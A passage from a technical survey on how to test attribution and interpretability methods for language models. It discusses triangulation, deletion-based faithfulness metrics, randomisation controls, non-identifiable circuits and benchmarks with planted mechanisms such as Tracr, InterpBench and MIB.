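| Black-box and white-box | Resampling and receiver heads | Effects of a sentence's position |
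| Black-box and internal causal | Deletion and attention suppression | An unusual context with one sentence missing |
| Black-box and internal causal | Resampling and attention suppression | Another sentence with the same information |
| White-box and internal causal | Receiver heads and attention suppression | The wording of one fixed trace |
| White-box and internal causal | Attribution patching and exact patching | An unsuitable corrupted prompt |

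Suppose attention suppression gives a sentence a high score. The score may be high only because blocking attention put the model into an abnormal state. Resampling uses only text that the model wrote normally, so a high resampling score counts against this explanation. Deletion would be less useful as a second method because, like suppression, it leaves the later text without a sentence it followed from. Neither resampling nor deletion would rule out a position effect, which the researcher can test for by comparing the sentence with others in similar positions.

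Shared assumptions can also make agreement on low scores much weaker evidence than agreement on high ones. If two sentences contain the same fact, suppressing one leaves the other available, and so does resampling one if the other came earlier. Both methods can then give a low score to a sentence that the model used. Redundancy doesn't produce high scores, so agreement on those is harder to explain away.

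### An acceptance rule with three tests

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a stricter standard for claims about circuits. A researcher should accept a proposed circuit only if it passes three tests:

- Necessity: removing the circuit's contribution weakens the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: copying the circuit's activations from another run transfers the behaviour.
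- Invariance: the effects hold across inputs that have the same meaning but a different form.

One proposed application is translation into French, where a model must choose masculine, feminine or gender-inclusive wording. The researcher prepares versions of a sentence in English, German and Spanish that require the same choice. Ablating the circuit should weaken the model's preference for the required form. Copying the circuit's activations from a sentence that requires a different form should shift the preference towards that form, but copying them from a sentence in another language that requires the same form should change little. Patching components that identify the source language should also have little effect.

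Long combines the results into one score, the share of these interventions whose effect falls within a range fixed in advance. The researcher runs the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and sets the passing score so that few of them pass. The score must also be high for each language separately.

This combined score can be high even when a circuit fails every necessity test. If the four kinds of intervention are equally common and the circuit passes all the other tests, it scores 0.75, which would be enough if the threshold were 0.7. Requiring a minimum score for each kind of intervention would prevent this. The paper sets out a protocol but reports no results, so we don't know how often the rule would reject false circuits or good ones.

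Despite its name, the rule combines several tests but not several kinds of method, since all the tests ablate or patch internal states and measure the same output. If patching creates an abnormal state that happens to produce the expected behaviour, several of the tests could mislead for the same reason. An added black-box test, such as editing the sentence in a way the proposed circuit should respond to, would have a different source of error.

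The tests also measure different properties. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A component with a backup can be sufficient without being necessary. The two tests should then give different results, and requiring a component to pass both would reject one that does produce the behaviour. Patching tests a weaker kind of sufficiency than this definition requires, as the "Nobel Peace" example showed.

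Passing all three tests doesn't make a circuit the only explanation, and Long acknowledges that several redundant circuits could pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied whether explanations are unique in networks small enough for them to list every candidate. Mahale cites their conclusion that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation. This problem is separate from the instability of circuits under different analysis settings, because it could remain even if every researcher used the same settings.

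### Keeping only what every method finds

Levins's slogan might suggest keeping only the units that every method flags. The error rates used earlier show how this rule would work on a text of 100 sentences, 20 of them important. The figures are averages and assume independent errors.

| Sentences kept | Important ones (of 20) | Unimportant ones (of 80) | Share of kept sentences that are important |
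|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one method | 14.0 | 24.0 | 37% |
| Flagged by both of two methods | 9.8 | 7.2 | 58% |
| Flagged by all of three methods | 6.9 | 2.2 | 76% |
| Flagged by at least one of two methods | 18.2 | 40.8 | 31% |

Each added method makes the remaining list more trustworthy but shorter. With three methods, the rule misses about 13 of the 20 important sentences. That may be acceptable to someone who wants a single well-supported example, but not to an auditor who needs to find every sentence that influenced a decision. The auditor would do better to start with every sentence that at least one method flags and test those further.

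Keeping only the sentences that both methods flag can be worse than using one method if the methods share errors. Suppose a common position bias makes two methods flag the same 24 unimportant sentences, but they find important sentences independently. Keeping only the overlap would leave all 24 unimportant sentences and 9.8 important ones, so the share of important sentences would fall from 37% with one method to 29%.

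The rule also fails when the methods measure different things. In the earlier two-input examples, leave-one-out deletion scores both inputs zero when either is sufficient, and restoring one input at a time scores both zero when both are needed. Keeping only inputs that score above zero on both measures would discard both inputs in each case, even though together they completely determine the output.

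A similar loss of information would occur with Heimersheim and Nanda's two circuits. If we kept only the components that both denoising and noising find, we would be left with just component C in each circuit and could no longer tell the two circuits apart.

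## Testing an explanation without knowing the true one

Researchers can save every activation a language model computes, but nothing in the saved data marks which activations are the reason for an output. Because they have no known correct explanation to compare an attribution with, they have to test it indirectly.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning (faithfulness). They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

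This distinction rules out some obvious tests. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they would have to know how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with evidence that people marked as relevant doesn't work either, because the model may have used something else, especially when its answer is wrong. By this standard, it may seem sensible that receiver heads attend to plans and checks, but that isn't evidence that they explain the model faithfully.

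Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

They also argue for measuring how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must lose some information, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input where it fails.

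### Deleting what an explanation highlights

The most common tests delete text. If the highlighted words were responsible for an answer, the model should become less confident without them and stay confident when it has only them. Let f be the probability of the model's original answer, x the whole text, e the highlighted part and x∖e the rest. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

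These definitions come from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023). Under them, higher comprehensiveness and higher sufficiency are both better, but many other papers reverse the sign of sufficiency. In one of the paper's examples, a model rates a short film review as positive with probability 0.7, which falls to 0.4 without the highlighted words, so the comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 0.65, the sufficiency would be −0.05.

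Highlighting more words usually raises comprehensiveness, so a fair comparison has every method highlight the same share of the text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages the scores over several shares, from 5% to 50% of the tokens.

A perturbation curve uses the whole ranking instead. The researcher deletes the top unit, then the top two, then the top three, and plots how far the log probability of the output has fallen each time. Suppose the drops are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1 for one ranking and 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1 for another. Both curves end at 1.1, but the area under the first is 1.95 and under the second 1.25. The first ranking scores higher because it puts the influential units earlier.

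### When a test repeats the method

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that one can score well on each of these measures by searching for the explanation with the best score. The paper does this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the resulting explanations were comparable to or better than those from LIME and other existing methods in a range of evaluations. A method can therefore score well on a test because it already measures the same thing as the test.

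This problem affects the evaluation of AttriCoT, whose default version deletes one unit of a prompt or reasoning trace at a time and scores it by the effect on each later unit. Wei and colleagues compared it with other methods on five datasets and four reasoning models. For each unit that a model wrote, they deleted up to the top 20% of the earlier units and measured the drop in its log probability. These are the areas for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with the same 14-billion-parameter model that Bogdan and colleagues studied:

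| Method | Area under the perturbation curve |
|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 216.7 |
| KL divergence after deleting each unit | 181.8 |
| The same, averaging logarithms | 169.5 |
| Ranking by a related model without reasoning training | 147.3 |
| Ranking by the model itself | 95.5 |
| Removing attention to each unit in one layer, untrained version | 87.4 |

The second and third rows adapt Bogdan and colleagues' attention-suppression measure, but Wei and colleagues deleted the units from the text instead of blocking attention to them. The top three methods therefore make the same deletions and differ only in what they record. AttriCoT records the change in the log probability of the text the model wrote, which is the same quantity the perturbation curve measures.

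AttriCoT's default scores are leave-one-out scores. If it ranks units by these scores, no other method can beat it at the first point on the curve. If the effects of separate deletions also added up exactly, no other ranking could beat it anywhere on the curve.

Leave-one-out deletion can do worse than another method on this test only when units interact. For example, the prompt might contain the two sentences that both give Tuesday as the meeting day, plus a greeting whose deletion lowers the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.9 to 0.88. Leave-one-out deletion ranks the greeting first, because deleting either Tuesday sentence alone has no effect. Deleting the top two units in this ranking removes the greeting and one Tuesday sentence, which leaves the probability at about 0.88. Shapley values rank the two Tuesday sentences first, and deleting both lowers the probability to about 0.1.

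The advantage doesn't guarantee a higher score in practice. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the KL measure scored 292.4 with Qwen3-8B and AttriCoT scored 291.7. The standard errors are about 3, so the two scores are effectively tied. AttriCoT had the higher average in every other combination of model and dataset.

The reported areas also lack a random ranking for comparison. Deleting a fifth of the earlier text in any order would probably lower the log probability somewhat, so we can't tell how much better than chance an area of 87.4 is. Some of the models that ranked units themselves received a worked example taken from AttriCoT's own output. The example raised the 14-billion-parameter model's area from 95.5 to 117.8, but this may be partly because it taught the model to imitate AttriCoT.

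### What deletion tests are good for

A developer may only want to know which earlier steps affect the model's next words when their text is removed. A method that measures this effect directly should score best, and the test then shows how close methods that need less compute come to that score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* describes this as a duality between defining an explanation and evaluating it, which implies that choosing a test also determines what an explanation should measure.

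The test deletes up to a fifth of the earlier units together, so a high area for AttriCoT shows that single deletions predict the effects of larger deletions, which its default version never tried. The test also meets Jacovi and Goldberg's requirements, because it needs neither a human judgement of the explanation nor a correct answer to the question.

Wei and colleagues conclude that AttriCoT's scores are the most "behaviorally faithful" of those they compared. That seems right if the behaviour is the model's response to deletion. It doesn't follow that AttriCoT would do best if the test resampled sentences, or that its scores describe the model's internal computation. A fairer test would use an intervention that none of the compared methods uses. This could need a lot of computation, since even the existing test needs more than the methods it compares. Its number of forward passes grows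 with the square of the number of units.

### Raising the scores without changing the answers

Deletion tests depend on how a model responds to damaged text, which its ordinary behaviour doesn't determine. Hsia and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that wraps around a text classifier:

1. A small detector decides whether the input is a normal text, the highlighted words alone, or a text without its highlighted words.
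2. If the text is normal, the program returns the original model's answer.
3. If the input contains only the highlighted words, it returns the original answer with probability 1.
4. If the highlighted words are missing, it gives the original answer a probability of 0.

The detector is easy to train because fragments look nothing like complete texts. On film reviews, with BERT models and 10% of the tokens highlighted, the program changed comprehensiveness as follows:

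| Highlighting method | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The F1 score on the original reviews stayed at 92.4, and the highlighted words were generally the same. Yet random highlights with the wrapper scored higher than any real method did without it.

Sufficiency rose much less, by 0.05 on average. It had little room to improve because the original model was already 85.8% confident when given only the highlighted words. The model was still 77.7% confident when those words were removed, so comprehensiveness could rise much further.

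The wrapper is a deliberate cheat that changes the model, so it gives neither method an advantage when two methods are tested on the same unmodified model. The result is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. Two models that behave identically on all normal text can have very different comprehensiveness scores, so a higher score doesn't show that one model's explanations are more faithful.

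### The replacement can decide the winner

Even for a single model, the deletion test can rank attribution methods differently depending on what replaces the deleted part. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) evaluated more than 15 methods on over 2,000 pictures using image classifiers, where deleted pixels can be replaced with black, an average colour, noise or a blurred version of their surroundings. The ranking changed greatly with the replacement.

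Even for a linear model, the attribution methods that are optimal in a deletion test provably depend on how the test replaces the deleted features. When it replaces them with zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out deletion are among the optimal methods. When it adds random noise to the features instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal.

An explanation method does better on a test that defines importance the same way it does. For example, let the output be 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so x₂ matters more by this test. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ matters more by the noise test. Gradient times input ranks x₂ first, which agrees with the zeroing test, while the plain gradient ranks x₁ first, which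 agrees with the noise test.

Picard and colleagues also examined the insertion test, which starts with an image made only of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first. The ranking of methods was more stable under this test, but that doesn't necessarily make it more trustworthy, because 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything the classifier normally processes. Most of the deletion score came from early steps, when the images were still fairly normal.

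The standard replacements also involved a trade-off, since those that removed more information left stranger images. Picard and colleagues reduced this problem by generating a replacement image that makes the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer zero.

These experiments aren't direct evidence about language models, but the linear example doesn't depend on the inputs being images. Researchers who test attributions for text must choose among deletion, a padding token and a resampled sentence. If a method scores best with only one of these, the result may reflect the choice of replacement.

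### Testing methods on models with nothing to find

A negative control runs a method where the right result is known to be absent. An early example for image classifiers is the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that a method scores highly. The test replaces a trained model's weights with random ones and checks whether the maps change. Some runs randomised all the layers, either at once or progressively, and others randomised only one layer.

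A model's weights store what it learned, so an explanation that doesn't depend on the weights can't describe what the model learned. One test compared the saliency maps of a model trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two ways of producing saliency maps, failed because they were insensitive to both the model's parameters and its training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. It also notes that some maps looked nearly the same but differed on a numerical similarity measure.

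A method can fail the test because of the task rather than a flaw in the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. If a picture contains a single digit on a blank background, almost any map will highlight the digit, whatever the model's weights are.

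Passing the test doesn't show that a method is right either. Suppose a method passes because its rankings for the trained and random models have a low correlation. Reversing both rankings leaves the correlation unchanged, so a method that always ranks the least important pixels first would pass too.

The same control would be useful for attention scores on reasoning traces. If receiver heads ranked sentences in much the same order in a copy of the model with random weights, the ranking would come from sentence position or other features of the text, not from anything the model learned.

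### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. With 200 independent tests and a 5% threshold, about ten will look significant by chance.

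*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are entirely random. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in its activations correlated significantly (at the 5% level) with whether a sentence was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment labels better than chance.

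The two results have different causes. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, as the paper acknowledges. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because its accuracy can be real. Even with random weights, the activations depend on which words are in the sentence, so a probe can learn that some words tend to be positive. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned to recognise sentiment.

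The paper recommends running the same analysis on suitable control models and comparing the results. Suppose a researcher analyses the trained model and 20 randomised copies. If training made no difference, the trained model would have the strongest result about one time in 21 (4.8%). A stronger result on the trained model than on all 20 copies is therefore evidence that the finding depends on training.

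Full randomisation is a weak control because almost any trained model differs from a random one. Researchers can run narrower tests by randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the model. Several of these controls need at most one forward pass.

The paper also recommends that researchers report uncertainty by repeating the analysis with different data, random seeds and settings. They should then report the range of explanations compatible with the evidence, rather than one circuit or ranking. Mahale's comparison of thousands of analysis settings shows how wide that range can be.

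### Plausible results that survived shuffling

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) applied controls to two popular methods for studying what language models represent. Neither method produces attribution scores, but both rely on assumptions that some attribution methods share.

They first looked at attention maps for signs of relations between words, such as a link from "Labradoodle" to "dog". They then shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the raw attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically meaningful. By the middle layers, the activations at each token's position had also become much less similar to that token's embedding, which is further reason to doubt token scores based on attention in later layers. However, they judged the maps by eye and reported no measure of how much structure survived.

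Abdelhalim and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict human-listed properties of a concept from its word embedding. On a list of 541 concepts, the predictions scored 0.25 on a version of F1. With shuffled properties they scored 0.10, and with random numbers 0.01. The researchers describe the shuffled results as nearly the same as the originals, but a drop from 0.25 to 0.10 is large.

Their case is stronger when the scores are compared with the highest the procedure could reach. Predicting the properties from themselves scored 0.27, and the equivalent limit for shuffled properties was 0.13. The real predictions therefore reached 93% of their limit and the shuffled ones 77%. Much, but not all, of the apparent success comes from the structure of the data.

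In another control, they replaced each concept's category with a random one, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They take this as a sign that the method is insensitive to meaning, but we would not expect a much larger drop when all the other properties stayed correct.

### What each test can rule out

Each test addresses a different reason to doubt an explanation, and passing it leaves others open.

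| Test | What passing it can rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, compared with a random ranking | The highlighted text matters no more than other text | The model may have responded to the gap, not to the lost information |
| Several kinds of replacement | The result depends on one replacement | All the replacements may share a flaw |
| Randomised weights | The explanation depends only on the input and the model's architecture | It may still misdescribe the trained model |
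| Many randomised copies | The difference from a random model is due to chance | The measured quantity may not be the one in the claim |

A failure also needs interpretation, since deleting a highlighted sentence may have no effect only because another sentence repeats it.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a demanding test of a mechanism may leave more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Different algorithms can compute XOR using different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

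The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested whether each candidate circuit still computed XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical operation, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

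They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and they could be matched to the network in 159 ways in total. The test therefore did not identify which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

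The count of 85 circuits may overstate the problem, because some circuits could differ only by connections that have little effect. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because the algorithms have different intermediate steps. Slightly larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

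Nobody can search a language model this completely. The largest network that Méloux and colleagues studied distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that the problem might be less serious in large language models, but argue that anyone who believes this should show why.

When several explanations pass the same tests, a developer who wants to predict what an edit will do can use any that predicts it correctly, but an auditor who wants to know which algorithm the model used can't choose between them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the auditor's problem, because several can be equally simple, and using one more neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation.

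Non-identifiability affects an inferred mechanism more than a well-defined score. For a given text and model, the drop in log probability from deleting a sentence has one value, even if many mechanisms could produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes different remedies for different sources of ambiguity. When too many flexible explanations fit the same observations, researchers should restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. When the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, they should try more targeted interventions. If several candidates remain, they should report all of them, which for the XOR network would mean both algorithms.

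## Models with a known, planted mechanism

Researchers can test an attribution method by building a mechanism into a model and checking whether the method finds it. How much of the right answer they know depends on how they planted the mechanism.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the result at the last position is 0.5. In the compiled model, an MLP layer marks every "x", and an attention head averages the marks over the tokens so far. Each variable has its own place in the activations, so researchers know what every activation means and which components produce the output.

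Compiled models differ from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share the same dimensions (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*).

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. A compressed model for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original was only about 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described the model exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method, not as full validation.

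### Models trained to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues train ordinary weights to follow a circuit they have chosen in advance:

1. Assign each step of the circuit to particular attention heads or MLP layers of a new model.
2. Copy an assigned component's activation from one input to another, make the same substitution in the circuit, and train the model to match the circuit's output.
3. Replace the activations of unassigned components too, and penalise the model if its output changes.

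An earlier version of this training left out step 3, so a model could pass every check on the assigned components while other components performed part of the computation.

InterpBench contains 86 models with planted mechanisms, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the indirect object identification task. For the 16 models in their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues trained each model until every substitution in a validation set gave the right result. This training establishes which components can change the output on the task's inputs, but not how each component carries out its step or whether unassigned components become active on other inputs.

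On these models, attribution patching of connections between components performed poorly. A version that averages the slope along a path, as integrated gradients does, performed about as well as a much slower search that patches connections exactly. This supports the earlier evidence that attribution patching's linear approximation is a serious weakness.

### Why a leaderboard differs from a known circuit

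*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mostly scores methods on natural models, whose true circuits nobody knows. It uses four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: choosing the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions.

For circuits, a method ranks the model's connections. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, patches the rest with activations from a paired prompt, and measures how much of the behaviour remains:

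f = ( m(circuit) − m(nothing kept) ) / ( m(whole model) − m(nothing kept) )

Here m is the difference between the logits of the two competing answers. Mueller and colleagues calculate f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot f against size. The area under this curve is larger for methods that find components which help with the task. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the whole model, so 0 is best. If f averaged 0.8 and never exceeded 1, the two areas would be 0.8 and 0.2.

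They also tested the methods on one InterpBench-style model with a known circuit. Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour, names task (0 is best) | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.28 |
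| Attribution patching, paired prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. This is weak evidence against exact patching, because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples to save time and tested only one planted model. The random ranking scored 0.44, which also suggests that the AUROC is noisy.

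On GPT-2, attribution patching did far better with paired prompts than with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark itself patches with paired prompts. The advantage disappeared on the known circuit. Information flow routes, a method that compares activations without intervening, did nearly as well as attribution patching on the known circuit but far worse on GPT-2. The leaderboard measures how well a method predicts the effects of one kind of patching, which can differ from how well it recovers a mechanism.

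*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several sets of scores was particularly effective on the circuit leaderboard. This shows that a combination can better predict the results of patching, but it doesn't show that the combination comes closer to the true circuit.

MIB's other leaderboard compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. To test a proposed location, a researcher copies the value there from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into a run on 17 + 25. If the location is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The best method overall was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in the activations so that copying the component along it has the expected effect.

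### Expected answers through a planted pathway

DAS can succeed by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use, like the idle unit in the three-unit network described earlier. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens by adding hidden pathways to the pretrained models GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen used two tasks. In one, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention changes the activations at one position and layer, and succeeds if the model then gives the answer to a paired prompt, such as one about a single key. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly by a clear margin.

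Each modified model has 24 planted units in a later layer. A unit's activity is

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to that layer's MLP at the last position, u is a chosen direction and b is a threshold. Liu and Chen found the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt and set b slightly above it. If the highest value was 3 and b is 3.2, the unit stays at zero on every prompt. An intervention that pushes u·x to 4 gives it an activity of 0.8. They also checked that the model's decisions on the prompts stayed the same.

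The pathways fall into two broad types. Out-of-range pathways produce abnormal activity in individual neurons. They consist of new units that act directly on the output, or units that drive either one existing neuron or 64. In-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen then compared each intervention's results when the planted pathways were on and when they were off, so they know exactly how much those pathways contributed. The pretrained model's own mechanism remains unknown, so an intervention that works with the pathways off could still depend on some other unnatural route.

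The next table shows the percentage of successful DAS interventions in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. Liu and Chen trained DAS with the pathways present. The ranges cover the three designs of out-of-range pathway.

| Model | Pronouns, out-of-range | Pronouns, in-range | Verbs, out-of-range | Verbs, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
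| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the pronoun task, DAS nearly always selected an out-of-range pathway over the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the part of the activations most likely to contain the natural signal, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples with out-of-range pathways, depending on the model and pathway. The planted pathway dominated 76% to 100% of those successes.

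The rates can be unstable. In one GPT-2 configuration that included several kinds of intervention, 246 of 1,024 successes reversed when Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. When they reran the same code on a different graphics processor, 66 of 853 reversed.

On the pronoun task, successful interventions that worked through a planted pathway produced activations closer to those from normal prompts than other successful interventions did, by two common distance measures. Checking for this resemblance, an obvious safeguard, therefore favored the wrong interventions.

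Liu and Chen got better results by testing the later layers. They confined each later neuron to the range it has when the model gives the same answer normally, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. For out-of-range pathways, this distinguished successes through the planted pathway from other successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. But the test detects the abnormal activity that these pathways are designed to produce. For in-range pathways in the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A variant that also covers combinations of neurons raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of those cases, but only to 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B on pronouns.

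In the unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successes from whole-activation patching, unrestricted DAS and other standard interventions. It flagged about 30% of successes on verbs when Liu and Chen barred DAS from a small part of Qwen2.5-7B's activations. The low rates suggest only that few successes relied on out-of-range activity, because the test also flagged at most 2.6% of successes that used planted in-range pathways.

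### When an intervention can serve as the standard

Researchers often judge a method by how well it matches the results of an internal intervention, as when they compare attribution patching with exact patching. This test is sound if they want to know what the intervention would do, but less so if they want to know how the model answers ordinary prompts.

On an ordinary prompt, every planted unit is below its threshold, so its slope is zero. A gradient method therefore assigns the planted pathway no effect, while an intervention may activate it. If the two methods disagree for this reason, the gradient result is wrong about the intervention but correct that the pathway plays no part in normal use. Counting every such disagreement as an error would penalise the gradient method for leaving out a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

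As with the idle unit, the warning applies most strongly to trained directions. Liu and Chen don't give a separate failure rate for copying a whole activation in the modified models. They reduced the problem in GPT-2 by penalising DAS for producing unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task with out-of-range pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes dominated by the pathway from at least 98.5% to below 5%. Even with the penalty, the restricted version of DAS still relied on the pathways for nearly all its successes.

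### A blind test on 16 models

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, planted the overall organisation of a model's computation instead of a single pathway. They ask whether a model stores information in one internal form that many later operations use, or keeps separate versions for different operations. They trained small six-layer models with four known designs:

- Shared: all operations use one common store.
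- Local: each operation has its own store.
- Mixture: the model combines common and separate stores.
- Distributed: the information is spread over many components.

The analysis used the models' activations and their responses to later operations, but not the labels. It classified 14 of 16 held-out models correctly and mislabelled two of the four local models, one as shared and the other as mixture.

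Guessing would give about four correct answers, so the method recovers real structure. Its errors matter because Ma and colleagues also applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B and concluded that both have a shared store. For both models, the closest alternative was the local design, which the method had mistaken for a shared one in one of four planted models.

Ma and colleagues wanted the method to label at most 5% of non-shared models as shared, but it mislabeled 1 of 12, or 8.3%. Twelve models were too few to establish a rate of 5% or less, because even with no errors, the true rate could plausibly have been above 20%.

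### Effects planted in real answers

Researchers can also plant effects in a model's recorded answers, without access to the model's internals. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) did this to test audits designed to detect bias against people with particular combinations of identities. They asked models to rate 10,000 invented people on questionnaires, varying six attributes such as gender, religion and caste.

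Suppose describing someone as a woman raises a model's anxiety rating by 3 points, and describing someone as Muslim raises its depression rating by 4. If the effects add, the ratings for a Muslim woman differ from the reference by √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. A common audit rule flags this combination because 5 is more than either identity produces alone, even though the identities don't interact.

Rahul and colleagues created data without interactions by rebuilding each person's ratings from the overall average, the average shift for each attribute, and the remaining variation, which was given a random sign. They then added interactions of known size to chosen pairs of attributes.

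When no interactions were planted, the common rule with its usual significance test falsely flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 pairs. A better significance test removed nearly all the false flags, but the rule then found only 32% of the interactions planted in one realistic pattern. Rahul and colleagues' own method, Addis, compares each pair's combined effect with the sum of its separate effects. It falsely flagged 0.09 pairs per dataset and found 84% of the same planted interactions. Addis has an advantage because the benchmark defines an interaction the same way Addis does.

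Even with planted data, the known answer can be slightly wrong. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the ratings to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire, the rounding alone created about three interactions per dataset. Addis then flagged at least one pair in 20% of the datasets that had no planted interactions.

On the real answers of 13 open models, the common rule flagged an average of 52 pairs per model and Addis flagged 22, with an overlap of only about nine. The planted data give a reason to trust Addis more, which the disagreement alone does not. But they can't be used to test a white-box method, because the altered answers didn't come from a model's internal computation.

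### Whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

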